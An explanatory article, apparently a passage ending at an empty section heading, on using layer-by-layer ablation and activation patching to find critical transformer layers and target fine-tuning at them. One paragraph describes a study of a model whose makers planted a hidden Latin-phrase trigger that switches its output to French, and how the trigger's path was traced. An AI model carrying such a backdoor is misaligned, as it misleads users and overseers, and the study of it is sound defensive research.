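# Ablation as a Way to Find a Transformer's Bottleneck Layer and Target Fine-Tuning at It

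## What are layers, ablations and bottlenecks?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It consists of a stack of similar units, called layers, that process text in order from bottom to top. In an ablation study, researchers disable parts of a trained transformer one at a time and measure how much worse the model performs without each. Some researchers then use the results to guide further training. They call the layer whose removal does the most harm the model's bottleneck, and train only that layer on the task they care about. This takes less computation than training the whole model and leaves most of it unchanged. But the layer whose removal does the most harm may not be the one most worth improving, and the word "bottleneck" tends to be used for both.

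### Layers and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Unusual words break into several tokens. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used a phrase of three Latin words that came to nine tokens. The model stores a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding for every token in its vocabulary, and it starts by looking up the embedding of each token in the text.

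The embedding is also the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. The name goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a channel that all layers communicate through and that does no processing itself. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

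Each layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, so that the vector at the word "it", for instance, can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and passes its vector through a large bank of simple units, or neurons. In their survey, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write what happens in a layer as two additions, leaving out a rescaling step that most such accounts ignore:

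x_mid = x(l) + attention(x(l))

x(l+1) = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Here x(l) is the stream as it enters layer l. Since both steps only add, they fold into one equation, with f_l standing for everything the two sublayers add between them:

x(l+1) = x(l) + f_l(x(l))

After each layer has done this, from the bottom of the stack to the top, the final vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers added. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with classical networks, in which each layer replaces the previous layer's output. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

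The addition makes it possible to remove a layer. If f_l is set to zero, the equation becomes x(l+1) = x(l). The next layer still receives a vector of the right length, containing the embedding and all the earlier contributions, with only one term missing from the sum. In a network without this bypass, everything the deleted layer was supposed to pass on is lost.

Before transformers existed, Veit, Wilber and Belongie showed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) that residual image classifiers tolerate losing a layer much better than plain ones. They trained a plain 15-layer network and a residual network with 54 blocks, then deleted single layers or blocks. Deleting any layer reduced the plain network to chance accuracy, but most single-block deletions made no noticeable difference to the residual network. Even with ten blocks deleted, it got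 only about a fifth of its images wrong. They explain that a signal can go through each residual block or around it, so n blocks offer 2^n routes from input to output, and deleting one block closes half of them. With three blocks, for example, four of the eight routes remain. The plain network has only one route, so deleting any layer cuts it.

The equation ensures that the computation still runs when a transformer layer is removed, but the model may need that layer to produce a sensible answer. The terms in the sum also depend on one another, because each later layer computes its contribution from the stream that reaches it. Removing one term therefore changes all the later ones.

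To learn whether a model needs a layer, one has to disable it. Comparing the stream before and after the layer is not enough, because each state is a running total of the layers' outputs, so the states resemble each other whether or not the layers are redundant. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measure how many distinct states a stream passes through, on a scale from 1, when all the states are alike, up to the number of layers L. They prove that even if every layer added something wholly unrelated to what the others added, the score would be 2L/(L+1), which is below 2 at any depth. Such a model with 32 layers would score 1.94 out of a possible 32.

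### Two kinds of ablation study

*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with applying the term "ablation" to technical systems. He proposed removing a system's components to see what each contributed. Machine learning researchers now use the word for two rather different experiments.

The kind of ablation that matters for finding bottlenecks leaves the trained model's weights alone and changes a component's output while the model runs. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple method, which multiplies the component's output by a gate before that output joins the residual stream. A gate of 1 leaves the model running normally, a gate of 0 removes the component's contribution, and setting the gate back to 1 restores the model exactly. Experimenters also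 replace the output with an average, or with the component's output from a different input. Zhang and colleagues' survey defines the effect as the change in a single number, such as the score of the correct answer, between the intact run and the altered one. When that number measures performance, the drop is the ablation damage.

The other experiment involves retraining. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines ablation as removing a feature or component, retraining the system without it, and comparing the results. In its example, a classifier reaches 88% precision with ten input features. If a version retrained on nine of them reaches only 55%, the missing feature was probably important. Papers that introduce a new design usually include such a study to justify its parts.

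These experiments can rank the same parts differently. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in images. Its encoder builds up features of the image, and its decoder uses them to place boxes around objects. DETR's designers varied the architecture before training and found that removing the whole encoder lowered average precision by 3.9 points, while removing the position information lowered it by up to 7.8. Hütten and colleagues later zeroed random portions of the attention weights in the trained model. The encoder's attention was the most sensitive of the main parts they tested, although they had expected it to be the least sensitive because of the earlier results. Zeroing half of the encoder's attention weights lowered box accuracy by 39 points, compared with 26 for the decoder's attention to the encoder.

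The two studies use different accuracy measures and make cuts of different sizes, so only their rankings can be compared. The reversal makes sense because a network trained without an encoder can find another way to do the job during training, while a finished network developed around its encoder and has no chance to adapt when it is removed. Ablating a trained model therefore measures how much the rest of the model has come to depend on a part. It doesn't show whether a different model could have learned to work without that part.

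### Training part of a model

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already been through general training, usually on a narrower task and with far less data. At each step, the training program computes how wrong the model's outputs are and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Freezing a weight means keeping it fixed during these updates, though the model still uses it to compute its outputs. Targeted fine-tuning updates only selected components, such as one layer, and freezes the rest.

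LoRA (low-rank adaptation) saves effort in another way. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. People commonly apply LoRA to every layer, but applying it only to targeted layers saves more. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, trained 167.8 million numbers when they applied LoRA to all the layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 10.5 million when they applied it to only two.

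The target can also be a circuit, a small set of components and their connections that largely produces one behaviour. A circuit might consist of a few attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) in several layers and an MLP sublayer in a later layer, so training a circuit differs from training a layer. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness by ablating or replacing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

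All these targets are parts defined by the architecture, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that networks do not naturally divide into those parts. Engineers chose the boundaries between layers, and training does not require a skill to stay within them.

### Three meanings of "bottleneck"

Suppose a restaurant's dishwashing machine is so slow that clean plates run out during the evening, which limits the number of dinners the restaurant can serve. If the machine breaks down, the staff wash up by hand and serve only slightly fewer people. If the head cook goes home, the kitchen can serve only bread and salad. Every plate reaches the dining room through a single hatch, which is wide and never crowded. A consultant who removed one thing at a time and counted dinners would report that the cook and the hatch were vital and the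 machine was a minor matter. If the owner then paid for a second cook or a wider hatch, the restaurant would still serve the same number of dinners.

In a transformer, a bottleneck is a critical layer, one whose ablation does far more damage than that of most others. There is no agreed threshold. In *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, Wietrzykowski (2026) classed a layer as critical if ablating it more than doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Nine of the thirty layers in the small model he tested were critical by this definition.

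The hatch is a sole path, a place a signal must pass through because no other route carries it. Kulumba and colleagues found one in a model whose makers had planted a hidden trigger, the three Latin words mentioned earlier, that switches its output from English to French. The trigger signal gathers at the last token position in the early layers and stays there through the remaining layers. They could stop the switch by corrupting that position at any layer, though doing so also harmed the model's other abilities. The sole path here is a position in the text, running through many layers. A whole layer is less likely to be a sole path, since anything already in the residual stream can go around it.

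A limiting layer is the one that would raise performance on a task the most if it were improved. This is the sense of "bottleneck" that matters when deciding what to train, and it depends on the effect of a change nobody has made yet. Ablation usually lowers performance, and only occasionally raises it by accident, so it can't directly measure that effect.

The senses of "bottleneck" are easy to confuse. Shao and colleagues set out to find a limiting layer, the stage of a model that holds back its performance, and they cite Liebig's law of the minimum, the agricultural principle that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. But in the same passage they propose to optimise the most "load-bearing" component, which is a critical layer, and that is what they test for. They store one block of layers at lower numerical precision and measure how far accuracy drops, then do the reverse, degrading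 everything except that block. For Llama 3 on school mathematics problems, they chose the first two layers because of the reverse test. In the first test, degrading those layers left accuracy at 60.3%, while degrading a block of middle layers left it slightly lower, at 59.0%, so on that test alone they would have chosen the middle block. All of these gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

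### From damage to training

If ablating a layer does great damage, the method infers that the function is located in that layer, and then that this is the layer to train. Each inference needs its own evidence. The title of Zhang and colleagues' survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, gives the same sequence in general form.

The measured damage from disabling a layer depends on the test text, the performance measure and how the layer is disabled. Wietrzykowski found that disabling layer 11, the most critical layer in his results, raised perplexity by more than 63,000%. However, he tested on only ten sentences, and he disabled each layer by overwriting its weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights. This replaces the layer's contribution with a different one rather than removing it, so some of the damage may come from the substitute.

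It is harder to infer what a layer does from the damage caused by disabling it. Wietrzykowski labels layer 11 the "Model brain" and the layers just below it "reasoning" layers because of how much perplexity rose when he disabled them, but he didn't test reasoning. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show how such labels can mislead, using a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip of an early games console and disabled its transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple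 operations, such as addition, that one game happens to need as it starts and another does not. To say that a layer performs a function, a researcher has to show what information the layer handles and what it does with that information, and damage alone doesn't show either.

Even if we knew for certain what a layer does, that would not show that it is the right layer to train. A layer can be essential to arithmetic and already do its part about as well as the rest of the model can use. The errors may then come from a layer whose removal would have little effect. One can test this by training the chosen layer, training other layers with the same data and effort, and comparing the results.

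## How is a layer-by-layer ablation carried out?

An experimenter looking for a model's critical layers usually works through these steps:

1. Choose a task, a set of test inputs and a measure of performance.
2. Run the intact model on the inputs and record its score as the baseline.
3. Disable one layer, run the same inputs, record the new score and restore the layer. Do this for every layer.
4. Rank the layers by how far the score fell.
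5. Open up the layers that did the most damage, and disable their sublayers, attention heads or neurons separately.

The ablation damage of layer l is a subtraction:

D(l) = P(M) − P(M without l)

Here M is the intact model and P its score. For perplexity, where lower is better, the subtraction goes the other way round.

A 20-point drop means more on a test where guessing already earns 50% than on one where it earns nothing. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, therefore divide out the score of a random guesser, r:

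R(l) = 1 − max(accuracy without l − r, 0) / max(accuracy of M − r, 0)

If a model gets 65% on a four-choice test and 45% without some layer, R is 1 − 20/40, or one half. A value of 1 means the ablated model does no better than guessing, and a negative value means removing the layer improved the score. The formula doesn't work if the intact model is itself no better than chance. This is a problem when using R to guide fine-tuning, because people often fine-tune a model on the tasks it does badly.

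The loop itself is simple. Most of the disagreement is about how to disable a layer and what to measure.

### What to put in the layer's place

The simplest way to disable a layer is to skip it, leaving the residual stream unchanged. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) do this to one sublayer at a time. For a head or a neuron, researchers call the same operation zero ablation, because it replaces the component's contribution with zeros.

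Zero ablation shows what happens when a component is switched off completely, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero isn't a neutral value for a component. For example, a layer might add much the same large vector to the residual stream for any text. Training would have adjusted the later layers to that vector, so removing it can disrupt them even though it carries no information about the text.

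In mean ablation, the experimenter records a component's output on many reference inputs and replaces the output with the average. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting an output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The scores it assigns to the possible next tokens are called logits, and the logit difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of a wrong answer, such as "Rome". In this example, the difference is 4.0, of which one layer adds 3.5. The same layer adds 3.0 on average over the reference inputs. For simplicity, the example assumes that the later layers don't react to the ablation and that only these two answers are possible. The probability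 of "Paris" is then 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the logit difference.

- Intact model: d = 4.0, probability 0.98
- Zero ablation: d = 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5, probability 0.62
- Mean ablation: d = 4.0 − 3.5 + 3.0 = 3.5, probability 0.97

The damage is 3.5 by one method and 0.5 by the other. Both figures are correct because the model depends heavily on getting some output from this layer, but very little on how that output varies between inputs.

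The second figure depends on the choice of reference inputs. If Paris were the right answer to nearly all of them, the layer would favour "Paris" by 3.0 on average, and substituting that average would still push the model towards the right answer. If half the inputs were about Rome, and the layer added −3.5 on those, the average would be 0 and mean ablation would do the same damage as zero ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, dealt with a less obvious way for the average to retain information about a prompt. They averaged each component's output separately at every token position, but only the longest prompts reach the last positions, so an average there can be nearly the same as the output for a single prompt. To avoid this, they pooled all the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

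In resample ablation, the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output on another, randomly drawn input. This shows whether it matters which input the output came from. The layer really can produce the inserted vector, but the vector may favor the wrong answer. If it comes from a sentence about Rome and adds −3.5 to the logit difference, the difference falls to −3.0 and the probability of "Paris" to 0.05. The damage is now 7.0, twice the damage when the layer contributed nothing.

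Li and Janson call this second kind of harm "spoofing", and distinguish it from "deletion", the loss of what the component had worked out about the input. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with the constant a* that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with a inserted, M)

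L measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. Li and Janson start from the component's mean output and adjust it by gradient descent to minimize L. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the value that minimizes L, because the damage from a random replacement is an average over the values it might insert, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

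Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. If the learned constant used in optimal ablation is a fair stand-in for missing information, the zeros themselves caused most of the damage under zero ablation on this task. Li and Janson acknowledge that a learned constant might activate mechanisms that the intact model doesn't use for the task, which would make the damage look too small, but they think this is unlikely on complex tasks.

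Noise is the other common replacement. An experimenter can add random noise to a component's output, but more often adds it to the embeddings of the key words, such as "Eiffel Tower", to find which components can restore the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested the usual recipe, in which the noise is three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, it produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 for recalling facts. The peak was much less distinct when they swapped the landmark for a similar one, and across settings noise gave peaks two to five times as high. In GPT-2 small, noise made an early head that normally helps with the John and Mary task look harmful. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had disrupted the head.

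All these replacements can push a model into internal states that it never reaches on ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods. The effect was harmless in some cases but triggered normally inactive computations in others. Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention has this effect, because the values of the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another, so changing one breaks the pattern. They think experimenters should worry about whether the new state passes misleading information to later layers.

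The choice of replacement tends to affect the size of the damage more than the ranking of layers. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) reports that zero and mean ablation ranked layers similarly but gave different amounts of damage. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first layer's MLP sublayer ranked first for factual recall in GPT-2 small under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping. Agreement is probably easier on first place than further down the list, though. Li and Janson's zero-ablation ranking had a correlation of only 0.59 with the ranking from carefully matched replacement prompts, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

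### Patching in both directions

A layer does many things at once. On "The Colosseum is in", the same layer might help to register that the text is English, that it mentions a landmark, and that a place name should follow. Ablating the layer disturbs all of these functions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend activation patching in most situations because it isolates one difference. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the activations (each component's output on that prompt), and inserts one of them while the model runs on a second prompt. If the prompts are "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", the change in the answer depends on the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the first prompt would pick out the parts that handle the language.

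The experimenter can patch in either direction between a clean prompt, which has the right answer, and a corrupted one. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the model no longer gives the right answer, the original activation was necessary. Denoising inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the model then gives the right answer, that activation was enough to restore it.

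Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose a late component C produces the answer only when it receives signals from two earlier components, A and B. Noising either A or B breaks the answer, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of the two signals, noising A does nothing because C still receives B's signal, but denoising either one restores the answer, so denoising finds both. An ordinary ablation sweep resembles noising, so it also misses components that can substitute for each other.

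Denoising can also mislead, because a late layer can get a high score for something that an earlier layer did. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" one position forward, and a neuron in the second layer detects the combination of "Nobel" and "Peace". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output.

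Zhang and Nanda report the effect of denoising as a fraction:

(d_patched − d_corrupted) / (d_clean − d_corrupted)

If the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, the patch has restored 6/8, or 75%, of the gap.

### Why the measure changes the ranking

Even with the same replacement, different measures can pick out different layers. For example, on a test of four questions with two possible answers each, the intact model might get them all right, with logit differences of 4, 4, 0.5 and 0.5.

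- Ablating layer A lowers the two large differences by 3, to 1 and 1.
- Ablating layer B lowers the two small ones by 1, to −0.5 and −0.5.
- Ablating layer C leaves every difference alone but lowers both answers' logits equally, so that half the probability goes to irrelevant words.

Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. In this example, the average covers only the answer tokens.

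| Layer ablated | Mean logit difference | Accuracy between the two answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 100% | 1.28 |
| A | 0.75 | 100% | 1.48 |
| B | 1.75 | 50% | 1.64 |
| C | 2.25 | 100% | 2.56 |

The critical layer is A when measured by logit difference, B by accuracy, and C by perplexity. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, so it misses large losses of confidence on easy questions but registers small ones on close questions. The logit difference counts changes in confidence equally on easy and close questions, but ignores anything that shifts the logits of the correct and incorrect answers by the same amount. Perplexity includes everything that makes the correct token less likely, but most tokens in a whole text are unrelated to the task.

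Heimersheim and Nanda favor the logit difference for exploring a model and accuracy for confirming a finding, since the correct answer is often what matters in the end. They also warn that a patch that only damages the model can raise the logit difference by making a confident wrong answer less likely. They suggest using several measures, which takes little extra computation once the model has run.

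Which layers seem important also depends on how the model is scored. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and scored them on the same exam questions in several ways. When they compared the likelihoods of the listed options, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle and late layers also caused large drops. In a written answer, one bad token can spoil everything after it. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier work, where models that lost a fifth to a quarter of their layers kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification tests but often did much worse on multi-step mathematics problems. An experimenter should therefore score the ablated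 model in the way people will actually use it, even though generating answers takes much longer.

### From a layer to its parts

Once a layer stands out, the experimenter can remove its sublayers one at a time. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that removing the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only that layer's attention sublayer raised it to 7.65, and removing only the MLP sublayer raised it to 12.35. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the MLP, which they think works together with the final matrix that scores the tokens. The two separate increases total 4.80, less than the 5.77 for the whole layer, so the effects of removing the two sublayers don't simply add.

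A model has more heads than layers, so testing them all takes more evaluations. The number is layers times heads per layer, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes, which came to 144 for the early language model BERT. Song and colleagues reduced the number by first finding a critical layer and then testing only its heads. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, removing certain heads individually lowered accuracy on school mathematics by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little effect. This shortcut can miss an important head in a layer that doesn't stand out. It also doesn't show how heads in different layers work together. To study that, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching, which changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves its other effects unchanged.

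### When either of two layers would do

Removing one layer at a time can miss a pair of layers that do the same job. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain among the players of a game, takes such pairs into account. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi apply it to sublayers, but the definition is the same for layers. Let v(S) be the model's performance when only the layers in the set S are running, and n the number of layers. The Shapley value of layer i is

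φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of layers in it. The first bracket is the probability that the layers in S are exactly those that come before i when all the layers are put in random order. So one can think of switching the layers on in random order, noting how much performance rises when layer i comes on, and averaging over all the orders.

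Suppose a model has two layers, and either is enough for a perfect score of 1. With neither, the score is 0. Removing layer 1 costs 1 − 1 = 0, and so does removing layer 2, so single ablation suggests that neither matters. For the Shapley value, layer 1 comes on first half the time and raises the score from 0 to 1. The other half of the time it comes on second and adds nothing:

φ_1 = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

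Layer 2 gets ½ by the same calculation, and the two values add up to the full score.

But if the model needs both layers, the Shapley values are again ½ each, because whichever layer is turned on second raises the score from 0 to 1. Single ablation now gives each layer a value of 1 instead of 0. Distinguishing layers that can replace each other from layers that depend on each other requires both measurements.

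Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much can remain undetermined when components are patched one at a time. Suppose the answer depends on two components through a cubic polynomial, which has ten coefficients, and one component feeds the other through a linear relation. Single patches can determine only seven of the ten dimensions, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, 71% is undetermined. In their tests on real models, single patches never missed the interaction completely, but it was usually far easier to detect when they patched both components together. The interaction can also be small. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small that handles the John and Mary task, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.6% in the median run.

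Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a large model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 64 sublayers, each of which can be on or off, giving 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) combinations. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed only groups of up to four neighbouring sublayers, which leaves about 250 combinations. They assume that distant layers interact weakly, so their estimate, like single ablation, misses cases where two distant layers can replace each other.

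### Cheaper estimates

One popular shortcut requires no ablation. Men and colleagues score each layer by how much it turns the stream's vector, in a measure they call Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos(x(l), x(l+1))

The cosine is 1 when the vectors entering and leaving the layer point the same way, so a layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores close to 0. One run through the test inputs gives every layer's score. Men and colleagues found that removing layers with higher scores tended to do more damage.

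However, a small change can still matter. If the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, the score is only 0.005, though that vector may contain the answer. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a transformer can have a layer with the lowest score of all, arbitrarily low, whose removal still takes accuracy from perfect to zero. In their construction, later layers amplify this layer's small change, while other layers make large changes that are irrelevant to the answer. In three real models, the correlation between the score and the actual loss of accuracy was moderate at best, with strengths of 0.46, 0.23 and 0.15.

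The cosine score takes less compute than measured damage, and it is also less sensitive to the text used to calculate it. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3's layers and tested the model on eight benchmarks. When they chose the layers by cosine, average accuracy was about 60%, almost regardless of the text. When they chose by measured damage, it was 65% with a mixture of the benchmarks' training questions, but only 50% with general web text. Measured damage is a better guide when the experimenter knows the task, but a worse one when the text used to measure it doesn't match the task.

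Gradients offer another shortcut. Training programs already compute the gradient, which is how fast a measure changes as each activation changes. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between the component's normal output and its replacement:

estimated damage = (normal output − replacement) · gradient

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores every connection between components with one forward and one backward pass through the model. ACDC, a search method that removes connections one by one, needs a forward pass for each.

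The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate between the normal activation and the replacement. In the Paris example, the probability of the right answer is 0.98, where the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.018 per unit of logit difference. Multiplying this slope by the layer's contribution of 3.5 gives a predicted fall of 0.06 under zero ablation, but the true fall is 0.36. The estimate would be exact for logit difference, because the example is linear in that measure. Real models aren't linear, so a common refinement averages the gradient at several points between the normal activation and the replacement, which requires more passes.

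The table gives the number of passes for T test inputs and N layers with H heads each, assuming one pass per input. A written answer takes one pass for each token generated.

| Method | Passes | 32 layers, 32 heads each, 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of input and output | T forward | 1,000 |
| Simple gradient estimate | T forward and T backward | 1,000 of each |
| Ablating each layer, with baseline | (N + 1) × T forward | 33,000 |
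| Ablating each head, with baseline | (N × H + 1) × T forward | 1,025,000 |
| Exact Shapley values of the layers | 2^N × T forward | about 4.3 trillion |

Optimal ablation also requires fitting a constant for each component. Running time doesn't always follow the number of passes. Hinostroza and colleagues timed the removal of a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, recomputing the scores after each step. The removal took about 9 minutes on average with cosine similarity, 4.6 hours with measured accuracy, and 10.4 hours with a gradient method. At that size, an experimenter can usually ablate every layer and has little need for a substitute. For the 70-billion-parameter version, they estimated that removing half the model by measured accuracy would take between one and nine days on two high-end processors, depending on the test data.

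## Which layers have ablation studies found to be critical?

The first layer or two are critical in almost every language model researchers have tested. Which other layers are critical depends on the model and the task. For example, a layer can be vital for school mathematics but matter little for trivia questions. Most of the studies below number layers from 0, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

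### The first sweeps, from 2024

Men and colleagues removed one layer at a time from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from Baichuan2, a mainly Chinese model of the same size. Removing a middle or later layer usually made little difference, but removing the last layer or one of the first few did more damage. In Llama 2, most of the damage from losing the last layer came from losing its MLP sublayer.

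Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi tested sublayers on six sets of questions and found a few early ones, which they called "cornerstone layers", where removing any one usually reduced a model's performance to the level of random guessing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the cornerstones were the MLP of layer 1 and both sublayers of layer 0. In the 70-billion version, they were the MLP of layer 3 and both sublayers of layer 0. Removing one cornerstone lowered performance by an average of 29.3% in the smaller model and 36.7% in the larger, compared with 1.6% and 0.9% for other sublayers. The cornerstones also had the highest Shapley values.

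The third model, Mixtral 8x7B, divides each MLP sublayer into eight "experts" and runs only some of them on each token. Removing a cornerstone lowered its performance by 23.5%, but it still scored better than chance on five of the six tests. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi think that using only some experts at a time stops the model from relying too heavily on one sublayer, but they tested only one model of this kind.

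In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark offer an explanation for the first layer's importance. They deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of open models. The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token, and swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them. But deleting the first layer was catastrophic. The researchers argue that this layer is an extension of the embedding, because it turns raw tokens into the form that every later layer needs. If they are right, deleting it does so much damage because the later layers depend on its output, even if its own computation is fairly simple.

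### Removing many layers at once

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a model to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers, choosing the block across which the residual stream changed direction least. This was usually a deep block that excluded the final layer. They then repaired some of the damage with a small amount of LoRA fine-tuning.

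They tested the pruned models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at these points:

| Model family | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

These thresholds apply only to this kind of test. After the repair, the models' error in predicting ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with more pruning, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. Any amount of pruning made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

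Men and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they removed 27% of the smaller Llama 2's layers. Its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score for summarizing news articles fell from 19.40 to 0.67. When they removed a quarter of the 13-billion-parameter version's layers, its summarization score fell much less, from 23.45 to 17.59.

More training only partly makes up for the missing layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* removed a quarter of the layers from three models, then trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K solutions generated by the intact models. Llama 3.1's accuracy recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Mistral's reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Longer training might recover more of the lost accuracy.

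### A complete profile of a small model

A pruning threshold doesn't show which individual layers are critical. Wietrzykowski profiled the 30-layer SmolLM2-135M layer by layer, overwriting each layer with the average of its neighbors.

| Layer | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | +2,737% |
| 2 | +186% |
| 3 to 7 | +8% to +23% |
| 8 | +2,396% |
| 9 | +378% |
| 10 | +9,871% |
| 11 | +63,419% |
| 12 to 22 | −0.6% to +28% |
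| 23 | +67% |
| 24 | +115% |
| 25 and 26 | +23% and +19% |
| 27 | +135% |
| 28 | +212% |

The intact model's perplexity was 22.6. Replacing layer 11 raised it to about 14,400, while replacing layer 17 lowered it to about 22.5.

Wietrzykowski's table also gives 0.0% for layers 0 and 29, which he classes as redundant, but these zeros are probably not measurements, because his replacement formula doesn't work for layers with only one neighbor. In a separate test, he added random noise, half as large as the weights' normal spread, to the weights of one layer at a time. Noise in layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289, so that layer is not redundant.

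The noise test reproduced only part of the central peak. Layer 11 still stood out, with a perplexity of 4,323, but layer 10 reached only 58.7, about the same as layers 1 and 8, though it had looked far worse than either in the first test. Much of layer 10's apparent importance in the first test may therefore come from the weights that replaced its own.

He also zeroed nine "redundant" layers together, which raised perplexity to 15.5 million. He took this as evidence that redundant layers make small but necessary corrections. However, his table labels exactly nine layers as redundant, including the first and last. If those were the nine he zeroed, the loss of the first and last layers could explain the increase.

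### Critical layers for mathematics

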